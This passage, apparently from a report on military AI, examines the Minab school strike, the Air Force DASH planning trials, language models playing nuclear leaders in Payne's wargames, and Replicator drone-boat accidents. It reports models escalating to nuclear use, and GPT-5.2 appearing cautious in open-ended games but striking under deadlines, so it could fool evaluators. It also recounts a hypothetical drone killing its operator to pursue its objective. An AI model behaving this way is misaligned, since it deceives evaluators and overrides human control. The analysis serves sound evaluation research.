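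The DIA's priorities help explain why the record went uncorrected. According to the New York Times, the agency had focused on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea, and had treated Iran's navy as less important. When Trump made the navy a leading target of the war, planners needed records that analysts had had little reason to maintain.

In July, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, by CNN's Zachary Cohen, reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in their databases that information on potential Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The warnings appeared inside the platform that staff used to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school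 strike, report reveals*.

A rough calculation suggests how much time heeding them would have taken. If re-checking a target takes half an hour, 20 analysts on 12-hour shifts could have re-checked 1,000 targets in about two days. If it takes four hours, they would have needed about 17 days. The half-hour and four-hour figures are invented for illustration. A delay might have let Iran move some of its forces, but fixed sites, such as a naval base and the school beside it, would still have been in the same place two weeks later.

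The UN mission agreed with part of this explanation but reached a harsher legal conclusion. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission rejected the idea that a missile meant for the neighbouring base had gone astray, and concluded that American forces had aimed at the school building. It found reasonable grounds to believe that they had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The forces may have aimed at the building because they believed it was a naval facility, but such a mistake would not settle the legal question, since an attacker must take feasible steps to verify a target.

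The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the strike had hit the school. An officer from outside Central Command, which ran the war, submitted findings in April, and Central Command has kept them since. A US official told CNN that the delay was for further examination, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. In October, sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. As of 22 November, the Pentagon had still not given a cause.

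### Whether AI contributed to the Minab strike

Three different claims about AI's role circulate, and the evidence for each is different.

No public evidence supports the claim that an AI model picked out the school as a target. Human analysts had classified the site as military years before anyone connected Claude to Maven. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said humans were at fault. Air Force Times quotes the director of a Ukrainian drone company, who had no inside knowledge but thought the attack was "almost definitely" a strike on coordinates that planners had supplied.

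A more modest claim is that Maven passed the old record on to planners. Albergotti's sources pointed to outdated, human-curated data that went into Maven. This could have happened without a trained model making an error, since an ordinary database would have returned the same coordinates. The software might still have mattered by putting the site on a long list that people had to review quickly.

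The last claim is that people relied on the software too much. Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found "an over-reliance on artificial intelligence" among the causes, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. This is the strongest evidence of an AI role, but the investigators' report is unpublished, and Bloomberg's summary does not identify the system or the step at which people relied on it. The finding contradicts Albergotti's sources less than the headlines suggest, because relying on software too much is a human error. His sources also spoke in March, before the investigators submitted their findings. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* called AI's role in the strike unclear, and that remains the safest description until the Pentagon publishes its report.

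Minab resembles concept shift in that the coordinates hadn't changed since analysts first recorded them, but by 2026 they marked a school. However, no model had to handle a situation its designers couldn't foresee. An analyst had seen the change, and the database included a warning about its age, so commanders could have reduced the risk by checking.

### Fewer civilian deaths or more errors

Supporters argue that such software can protect civilians by finding contradictions that tired analysts miss. In its April 2026 targeting doctrine, the Pentagon expects AI to verify data by comparing several sources. In Bloomberg's *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, several experts suggest automatic checks against public sites such as Google Maps, with anomalies passed to a person. Such a check might well have found the play area at Minab.

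It would also take little staff time. Suppose software compares 13,000 targets with public maps and finds something odd at 3% of them. Twenty people could spend half an hour on each of those 390 sites and finish within one 12-hour shift. Without the software, spending half an hour on every target would take the same team 27 shifts. Automation would then increase the time people spend on doubtful cases while reducing the average time per target.

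Critics reply that armies use the saved time to attack more. ARI credits Maven with improving accuracy and reducing analysts' errors, but warns that speed and volume weaken human oversight and let errors spread faster than people can catch them. The number of wrong targets is the error rate multiplied by the number of strikes, so a more accurate system can still do more harm if the army strikes more often. An army that strikes 100 targets a day with a 5% error rate hits five wrong ones. To keep that number at five, the error rate must fall below 1.5% at 342 strikes a day and to 0.5% at 1,000.

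This argument assumes that the software raises the number of strikes. If an army had a fixed list of targets and would attack them all anyway, greater speed would only finish the list sooner, and any improvement in accuracy would save lives. Steckler concludes that AI systems significantly increased both the speed and the scale of American strikes in Iran, which supports the assumption. In Gaza, a policy of attacking junior militants required a way to find thousands of them, and the officers' account suggests that Lavender made such a policy practical.

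There is little evidence that the software makes targeting more accurate. Neither army has published error rates for targets chosen with and without it. ARI gives no rates for Maven either, and the study it cites when describing the system dates from 2016, a year before the Pentagon launched the project. The evidence that the software leads to more errors is also incomplete. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told a hearing in April that Americans had read of 22 schools being hit, but that figure doesn't show who hit them, whether they were the intended targets or what software the planners used.

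A rival explanation for the harm is that the institutions around the software changed. In September, Representative Thomas Massie introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth, accusing him of having dismantled the Pentagon's offices for reducing civilian harm and removed its most senior military lawyers before the school strike. Massie is a political opponent of Hegseth, and Central Command says that reducing civilian harm is one of its priorities. It held a symposium on the subject in October. If the accusations are true, the United States increased the number of targets while cutting the staff whose job was to question them, and the same software might have done less damage with more of those staff in place.

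More alerts will not help if commanders can dismiss them without consequence, as they reportedly did before the Minab strike. The proposed map comparison has the same weakness, because it also produces a warning that a hurried commander can dismiss. It would probably work better if an unresolved warning blocked approval until a named officer had examined the site, although this would also delay strikes on urgent targets.

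Armies also need to learn what went wrong in time to correct other records with the same fault. After a notable strike, DIA analysts almost always review all the relevant images and intelligence in the third stage of damage assessment. CNN's sources said nobody had ordered this review for Minab by early July, although an official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews from that investigation, so commanders still approving strikes in Iran could not use them to check their own targets.

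## Planning software and language models in simulated conflicts

Planning software proposes what to do about targets, whereas the software used in Gaza and Iran proposed the targets themselves. A staff officer describes the situation, such as a damaged air base whose aircraft need somewhere else to land, and enters the commander's aims and lists of available aircraft, fuel and weapons. The software returns several courses of action, each setting out which units go where, with what and in what order.

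A course of action can read well and still be unworkable. It might send an aircraft further than its fuel allows or assign one tanker to two places at once, and a reader who doesn't know the tanker's schedule won't notice. Plans are also harder to score than image labels, which are either right or wrong. A military problem may have several good solutions, and nobody can be sure a plan works without carrying it out. The public evidence therefore comes mostly from simulations.

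### The Air Force's DASH experiments

Since 2025 the US Air Force has run trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Company programmers and a military team spend about two weeks in Las Vegas writing software alongside battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. The first three trials covered different parts of the planning process.

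| Trial | Task | People alone | With software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide what can be done about an object, from attack to rescue | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build a full course of action | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable | Under 1 minute, 97% of plans viable for the best tool |

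In DASH 1, American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the Air Force's own account, reports that the software's errors were on par with people's. Everyone used the software in the second round, so practice may explain some of the sevenfold gain.

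Estimates of the gain in speed in DASH 2 range from 16-fold to 400-fold. Cutting 16 minutes to eight seconds is a 120-fold gain. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives 400-fold because it counts plans per minute, and the software also produced more than three times as many plans. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, put the gain at 16-fold in a press statement quoted by DefenseScoop.

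Official accounts of quality differ too. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) puts the software's accuracy on par with that of people. In September 2025, Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of the plans would not have worked. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a weapon with an infrared sensor sent against a target in cloudy weather, an error that is hard to notice without checking the forecast. Both accounts could be right, because people also write plans that don't work.

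Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, only 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid. At that rate, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be faulty, and an officer who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need 50 hours to check them all. In practice the officer would look at only the top few, which may all have the same fault if the programmers left weather out of the calculation. Such a fault is easy to fix once someone finds it. The Department of War reports that a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

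DASH 3 produced the result most favourable to the software. The best tool's plans were viable twice as often as those of the American, Canadian and British staff. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the organisers saw no hallucinations (incorrect or irrelevant output).

Part of the gap comes from comparing the best of several tools (97%) with people in general (48%). Ohlund gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the staff's normal training, such as protecting a disabled ship, and gave the staff an hour to solve them after reading about 20 pages of new material. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The staff also had to use unclassified approximations of the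 networks and performance data they normally work with.

In DASH 3, it was the people who faced a distribution shift. The software received the same 20 pages but, as Ohlund said, "The computer does not forget." However, the company behind the 97% tool had first adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance so its software could use them.

The software therefore coped well with new situations that someone had already written down. The DASH 3 simulation did not fully include weather, the factor missing from the faulty plan in DASH 2. Human operators added weather effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97% figure doesn't show whether the tool would have checked for cloud before choosing a weapon.

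The 48% also understates what a human staff can deliver. If planners write three plans, each with a 48% chance of being viable, the chance that at least one is viable is 1 − 0.52³ = 86%, provided the faults are independent, though the planners still have to recognise the good one. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use or could replace human planners. The most useful figure would therefore be how often a person using the software approves a faulty plan, which the Air Force's account of DASH 3 doesn't give. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said she was sceptical at first but came to trust the tools, whose output was sometimes "about 80% solutions". Trust gained in a simulation with little weather may be too high for a real operation.

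Errors can also build up across steps. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's framework. If software got each step right 97% of the time and nobody corrected the mistakes, the whole plan would be right about 67% of the time (0.97¹³).

In May 2026 the Air Force began joining the steps in a larger experiment called MASH. One tool recommended actions, another ranked the weapons for them, and a third added the supporting forces. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* reports that Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team could complete five or six taskings in the time it had previously needed for one. This is one operator's estimate of speed. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that early trends also showed faster decisions, but that the analysis was still under way.

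### Language models as national leaders

In DASH, the commander had already decided what a plan should achieve. A leader in a crisis must decide what a piece of territory is worth and what risks to take for it. Goldfarb and Lindsay would call this judgment rather than prediction. Researchers have tested language models on such decisions by having them play national leaders in simulated conflicts.

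In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), they found that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Payne objects that such studies typically ask for a single decision or use very simple rules, so they cannot show how a model builds a reputation or learns about its opponent.

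Payne, of King's College London, therefore ran longer games with three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. In each game, the two models played the leaders of nuclear superpowers in one of seven crises, such as a contest over resources or a fear that the other side would strike first. One country had better technology, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader willing to take risks.

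Each turn went as follows.

1. Both models assessed the situation, their own abilities and their opponent.
2. They predicted the opponent's next action and stated how confident they were.
3. They announced an intention publicly and chose an action privately. The two didn't have to match.
4. The program carried out both actions at once. Occasionally it replaced one with a more escalatory action, to imitate an accident, and told only the side responsible.

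The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne scored each action for escalation, but the models did not see the scores. Complete surrender scored −95 and a return to the starting position scored 0. Nuclear alerts and posturing began at 125, tactical nuclear use at 450 and threats of strategic nuclear attack at 850, while all-out nuclear war scored 1,000. The scores rank the actions, but an action at 900 isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one at 450.

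Each model made 14 appearances, counting both sides of the game against its copy. Payne's percentages imply these counts:

| Highest level reached, at least | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125) | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Tactical nuclear use (450) | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Strategic threat (850) | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of the games, meaning alerts and posturing rather than nuclear use. The table's row for tactical use appears to count every action from 450 upwards, which would include a strategic threat at 850 even if the model never fired anything. Nine of Claude's 12 entries in that row reached 850, so the table doesn't show how many of them involved a nuclear strike.

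Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it but reached it twice, when the accident rule raised its choices of 725 (an expanded nuclear campaign) and 950 (a final nuclear warning). Some of Payne's footnotes nevertheless describe GPT-5.2 as having chosen all-out war.

Eight of the 30 actions ranged from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model ever chose one of them, even when losing. Nuclear threats rarely made an opponent back down. The other side de-escalated after only 25% of actions at the nuclear level.

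GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the scenario set a deadline. In open-ended games it lost all four matches against the other models, and its median peak was 175. With a deadline it won six of eight, and the median rose to 900. In one game it mostly acted with restraint for 18 turns, then on the 19th chose a nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of not following through on threats.

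An evaluator who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises could have mistakenly judged it cautious, as Gemini did. Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time limit as well as the scenario and the opponent. He acknowledges that each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

### Different answers to the same question

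A staff that consults a language model also needs similar advice each time it asks the same question. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) compared pairs of written answers from five models. Each model's answers varied far more than changes in wording or sentence structure would explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most. The answers varied less when the question concerned a specific incident, perhaps because such questions have fewer sensible answers.

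The researchers ran the models at their default temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. Suppose a model recommends a blockade 60% of the time and negotiations the other 40%. Two officers who each ask once will get different advice in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of cases. If each officer asks five times and takes the majority answer, they will still disagree in 43% of cases. A lower temperature would make the answers match more often, but it would also hide how close the choice was.

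The models in the 2024 comparison with experts also gave different answers depending on how a question was framed, and adding a deadline itself changes the prompt. In a real crisis, one officer might write that a ship "entered" disputed waters and another that it "intruded". If the model's advice differs between the two, the officer's choice of word will influence the decision without the officer realizing it.

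### From a simulated leader to a real adviser

Payne's models may have escalated because his games had winners, and a side that was behind at the deadline lost. Under those rules, a nuclear attack near the end can be a good move, because the game stops before either side faces the consequences. GPT-5.2's stated aim of forcing a halt "before Turn 20" suggests that it took the deadline into account. The same rules might explain why no model made a concession. Payne offers two other possible explanations, that training makes models less able to capitulate or that they reason as if any concession would ruin their reputation.

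The results are still relevant despite this objection, because a military staff that asks a model how to stop an enemy by Friday has also given it a deadline and something to win.

The prompts also gave the models characters. Payne's briefing described one of the leaders as unpredictable, so Gemini was partly repeating the briefing when it wrote that its "reputation for unpredictability" was a tool. The briefing probably doesn't fully explain this behavior, because Gemini presented unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, Claude in 14% and GPT-5.2 in none.

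A planning tool also has a different job from a simulated president. It offers options to a person, who can ask for some that involve concessions, while Payne's rules made each model commit to a single action every turn. His results therefore don't show what options the models would offer a general, let alone how they perform the narrower work they have done in real targeting.

Payne's tournament had no human players. He calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but real leaders have never had a crisis that ended on a fixed turn, and people playing under the same rules might also have used nuclear weapons at the last moment. The 2024 comparison with experts is stronger evidence of how models differ from people because both faced the same crisis, although experts in a wargame risk nothing either. Payne says such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate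 them against human reasoning.

The samples are small too. Claude never reached all-out war in 14 appearances, but a model that reached it 19% of the time would have about a one in 20 chance of never doing so in 14 independent games.

Payne's models were newer than those of 2024 and still tended to escalate. He also sees parallels with a 2025 tournament in which an earlier generation of models played the prisoner's dilemma, a game about cooperation and betrayal. Across nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's model played ruthlessly, while OpenAI's cooperated even when this made it lose. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends testing of frontier models to proliferation and arms control.

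Better prompts may help, and *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) addresses escalation in models that armed forces buy ready-made. But even if an instruction makes a model less likely to escalate, another change to the prompt may undo its effect. GPT-5.2 was already restrained in open-ended games, but not when it faced a deadline. Anyone relying on such an instruction would have to test it in many scenarios, including some written by people trying to make it fail.

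### The drone that attacked its operator

DASH and Payne's games had these weaknesses, but they were actually run, whereas the Air Force says it never ran the simulation described in one of the best-known stories about military AI.

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He described a simulated drone that had to find surface-to-air missiles while a human operator approved or refused each attack. He said the drone killed the operator for keeping it from its objective. The Society published his remarks in a conference report, and a screenshot of it circulated on Twitter, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* described the simulation as having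 taken place.

On 2 June the Society added a notice that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had run any such simulation, in a statement quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. The War Zone added the correction to its article *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test*. An Instagram video repeated the original claim on 2 June, and *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023) corrected it on 5 June.

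Every version of the story went back to one speech, which offered no data that a reporter could check, so a dozen articles were no better evidence than one. The story seemed credible because a named officer with a relevant job had told it in detail and a professional society had published it. Payne's 95% could spread in the same way, as a claim that models fired nuclear weapons in nearly every game. But he has published his code and results, so readers can find out what the figure measures.

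Gizmodo Australia reported that Hamilton stood by the idea, saying the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to know that the outcome was plausible. He may be right, because software that earns points only for destroying missiles would score higher if nobody could refuse an attack. But whoever invents the scenario also decides how the software earns points, so the story is not evidence of how often a real system would behave this way.

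## The Replicator programme and the causes of slow deployment

Replicator was the Pentagon's attempt to move autonomous hardware quickly beyond experiments. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced it in late August 2023 and promised the armed forces autonomous drones "at a scale of multiple thousands" within 18 to 24 months. The drones were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose. American military leaders wanted swarms of them in the air and on the water to slow a Chinese advance across the Taiwan Strait. By the end of the two years, in August 2025, units had received hundreds of drones.

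### Hundreds delivered, thousands on contract

The Pentagon has classified the exact number, according to The Washington Times (2025), so the figure of "hundreds" comes from officials, many of them unnamed. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites one former official for it, while DefenseScoop (2025) cites several current and former officials.

T.S. Allen, who directed the programme until a few months before the deadline, also counted hundreds of drones delivered, according to *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025). MeriTalk reports that thousands more were on contract. Allen and the critics therefore agree on roughly what happened but disagree about whether drones on contract count. Hicks had promised to deliver the drones to troops, and by that standard the programme missed its target.

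Steckler found that most of the drones delivered were Switchblades. These loitering munitions cost about $100,000 each and had already struggled in Ukraine. Replicator had about $1 billion, enough to buy 10,000 of them. Some of that money went on much more expensive boats, so 10,000 was never realistic, but the price of a Switchblade doesn't explain a total in the hundreds.

Supporters told The Washington Times that Replicator's real achievement was to change how the Pentagon buys such systems. The Navy's behaviour gives some reason to doubt this. At the Senate Armed Services Committee's April 2026 hearing, *To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, Senator Rick Scott said that Replicator had forced the Navy into a one-time purchase of small drone boats. He also said that the Navy had planned in 2025 to cut the whole effort, and that Congress had to "drag the Navy forward"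 with $3.6 billion for unmanned surface vessels.

### Three accidents with drone boats

Replicator's boats included the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot speedboat. BlackSea Technologies builds the boat, but L3Harris and Anduril each wrote software to steer it. A fault can therefore lie in the boat, the steering software or the connection between them.

In May 2025 the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software, when boats rejected their instructions and idled. Military personnel towed them in overnight, finishing at nine the next morning, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, summarising the same report, says over a dozen boats idled, so 30 may be the number the Navy meant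 to launch.

Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless somebody corrected the software's configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. According to Chomsky, Anduril blamed a software fault and said it had fixed it before testing resumed. The company added that large exercises, which combine systems whose makers worked from different assumptions, are the right place for faults to appear.

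Idling is a sensible default for a single boat that receives an instruction it can't accept, but a dozen or more boats drifting overnight are a hazard to the vessels around them.

The next accident happened on 23 June at Channel Islands Harbor, while support boats were towing GARCs out to sea. Manson's book on Project Maven gives the fullest account, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). The GARCs' engines were in neutral, and their autonomy software was supposed to stay off until they were well away from shore. An operator on the dock accidentally sent one of them a message that released the safety lock on its autonomy mode.

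That boat ran L3Harris's software, which required it to keep 80 metres from every other object. It was still tied to its towboat when it sped away. It slowed, sped up again and swung from side to side in front of the towboat, which capsized and threw its captain into the water. The drone boat then turned back and drove towards him at speed, for reasons nobody has explained. Another captain steered his own boat between them, and a third towboat picked up the man in the water. The incident lasted three minutes, and the captain who was thrown overboard escaped without serious injury.

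In the Navy's first public explanation, a spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* referred to "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on" but did not answer when asked whether a person or a malfunction had caused it. According to Manson, a safety investigation traced the command to the operator's mistake. L3Harris told her that the operator did not work for the company.

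In July a drone boat stalled during another Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix its software, a second drone boat ran into its side, flew over the deck and landed back in the water. A Reuters investigation, republished by Dawn as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), identified the builders as Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) judged from the video that the stalled boat was a Saronic Corsair and the one that hit it was a GARC. The Navy and both builders declined to comment.

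| Accident | Software | People | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| May: boats idle | Anduril acknowledges a fault | Sailors say company staff misguided them | Systems whose makers worked from different assumptions |
| June: towboat capsizes | The boat tried to keep its distance while tied to another vessel | An operator released the lock by mistake | One remote message could switch on autonomy during a tow |
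| July: boats collide | The drifting boat had a software fault | Human error, not specified | Onboard systems and outside software failed to communicate |

The July row is the least certain because it rests largely on one anonymous source. The source told Reuters that both the June and July accidents involved a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats and the external autonomy software. Reuters does not report whether the moving boat detected the one in its path.

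The June accident began with the operator's mistake, but a safer design would have ignored the message while the boat was under tow. The repairs support this reading, because engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made each boat display its operating mode prominently. The 80-metre rule also assumed that the boat was free to move away. This was a minor example of a model being used in conditions it did not fit, but those conditions were foreseeable because the test plan called for towing.

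After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, according to Reuters. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. Manson reports that rival companies agreed to start sharing safety lessons. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that Pentagon policy did not require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases, although that review covered all kinds of AI, not weapons in particular.

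### Which barriers held Replicator back

Steckler identifies eight barriers to military AI: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. He argues that they overlap, and he doesn't rank them for any single programme. An account of Replicator has to explain both why the Pentagon received so few drones and why those it received could do so little by themselves.

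By Steckler's figures, Ukraine deploys roughly 9,000 drones a day, even though its engineers face the same limits on onboard recognition as American ones. It works around those limits by using human pilots, and trained more than 50,000 of them in 2025. Unsolved problems of autonomy can therefore explain why a country's drones still need pilots, but not why it has few drones.

The way the Pentagon bought the systems better explains why so few were delivered. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a main cause. Hicks had avoided creating a separate budget because she thought using the services' existing funds would be faster. But the services then required Replicator to use their existing contracts, and a committee of the services chose the aircraft. Even the Switchblade was managed by two offices, one for the aircraft and one for the munition.

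People who worked on Replicator have a reason to blame procedure for its disappointing results, but other evidence supports them. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that major American weapons programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. By contrast, LUCAS, an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, was flying in combat less than a year after a small company called SpektreWorks won a $30 million contract for it in summer 2025. The Pentagon can evidently buy a simple drone quickly when one office wants it and a working design exists.

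High manufacturing costs in the United States probably explain part of the shortfall in aircraft. American rules keep Chinese components out of weapons, and one manufacturer told Steckler that this makes a drone "literally 100 times more expensive" to build, which sounds like an exaggeration. Labour also costs more, since a Ukrainian drone worker earns around $500 a month and a comparable American about ten times as much. Production seems to be less of a constraint for the boats. BlackSea was building dozens of GARCs a month in 2025 and had delivered more than 100.

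Technical problems explain much more about what the boats could do. In Manson's account, Replicator's creators never became comfortable putting live ammunition on an unmanned vessel. Austin Gray of Blue Water Autonomy, which builds unmanned ships, told Steckler that these ships still detect whales and dolphins less well than people do, because there are too few images to train on.

Rebecca Gassler, who runs the Navy's purchases of robotic systems, disagrees. She told the April hearing that "the constraint is no longer engineering" and that the difficulty is adopting new technology fast enough. As evidence, she said that after the war with Iran began, the Navy received some boats within a week of ordering them. Fast delivery doesn't show how much the boats can do without a crew.

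GAO's figures on fast-tracked programmes in general also count against her argument. Of 40 programmes that used the Pentagon's fast-track route between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technology. Eight of those 18 are still on that route, and seven of the eight have not finished developing the technology. The fast track covers programmes from missiles to satellites, so the figures don't measure autonomy specifically. But they suggest that some delays blamed on bureaucracy began when officials approved a weapon before its technology worked.

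The technical and organisational failures both involved poor integration. In at least two of the boat accidents, there were problems getting different companies' products to work together. Replicator also sent drones to units without new doctrine on how to use them. Steckler illustrates the effect of such gaps with a case from outside the programme. In 2024, during the fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, a warship's captain delayed installing an AI update because he was unsure about relying on it in combat.

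Culture is harder to test as a cause, because it can delay a good system or keep a bad one in service. In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force paired Apache helicopters with drones, and its commander said that mission success rose from 80% to as much as 95%. From 2014 the Army tried to repeat this with the Shadow, an ageing drone that took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather that Apaches could handle. Crews began leaving their Shadows at home when they deployed. The Army still named Steckler's own squadron its best aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing, which the Army kept until 2025. Its habit of rewarding persistence kept a failing system in service.

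Politics and oversight explain the least about slow deployment. Congress gave unmanned boats more money than the Navy had asked for, although its short-term budgets make companies reluctant to invest. Steckler uses "oversight" to mean the time people take to approve a mission or an attack. Pilots waited about five minutes for clearance to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Such delays limit how often a force can use its armed drones, but they can't explain why drones weren't delivered.

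### How many trials a reliability claim needs

Testing can keep faulty weapons out of service, though it has a reputation for holding weapons back. THAAD, a missile-defence system, began tests in 1995 and reached units only in 2008. It kept failing the tests, so skipping them would have put a faulty system into service sooner. Its manufacturer told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame for the failures. The Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, also took years to clear for operations. It first flew in 2013, a year after the contract, and was not cleared until 2019.

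Steckler attributes the poor performance in Ukraine of the Switchblade, one of Replicator's drones, partly to limited initial testing, which had not prepared it for heavy jamming. Because that testing was limited, it did little to delay the Switchblade, but testing is a serious obstacle to deploying an armed boat that has to operate by itself near friendly ships.

Showing that a weapon rarely fails is difficult partly because it takes many trials. If a weapon fails in a fraction p of its uses, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A weapon that fails once in 1,000 uses has a chance of 0.999²⁹⁹⁵, or about 5%, of passing 2,995 trials in a row, and a weapon that fails more often has a smaller chance. So if evaluators run about 3,000 representative trials and see no failures, they can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

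| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 1 time in 10 | 29 | 3 days |
| Less than 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 month |
| Less than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 months |
| Less than 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 8 years |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to support the one-in-1,000 claim to about 4,740, assuming the engineers don't change the weapon. If they repair the fault, strictly speaking the count starts again, because the repaired weapon is a different one. In practice evaluators keep some of the old results when a change is small, but somebody has to judge how small it is, and a small adjustment to a trained network can alter its behaviour in situations nobody thought to check.

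Anduril's thousands of tests a year don't support this kind of claim, because they cover many products and the engineers change those products as they learn from the tests. This helps them improve a drone but makes its performance hard to measure. In *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, Reuters could not establish how many test flights of the company's Altius drone had failed.

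The trials must also be representative, which is harder than making them numerous. Suppose a boat never fails in clear weather but fails 5% of the time in fog. If 1% of its trials take place in fog, its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 2,000. The claim that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses is true under those conditions, and the boat has about a one-in-five chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure. In a strait that is foggy half the time, it would fail in 2.5% of its uses, or one in 40, and the claim would be false.

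Evaluators can guard against this by testing each condition separately. They would need about 15,000 trials in total to support the one-in-1,000 claim for each of five conditions (clear weather, fog, darkness, heavy seas and jamming), and more for combinations such as fog at night. Simulation makes that many trials practical, though it has the limitations Cummings warned about.

Many weapons don't need such a strict standard. Ukraine used to take one to two years to approve unmanned systems and now takes as little as two weeks. At ten trials a day, two weeks allows 140 trials, enough to claim a failure rate below about one in 47. That rate is adequate for an expendable FPV drone, and one Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if a system goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". But it is far too high for an armed boat that might mistake a ferry for a warship. The Pentagon nevertheless made heavy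 cuts to its testing office in May 2025.

### Why older weapons already fire by themselves

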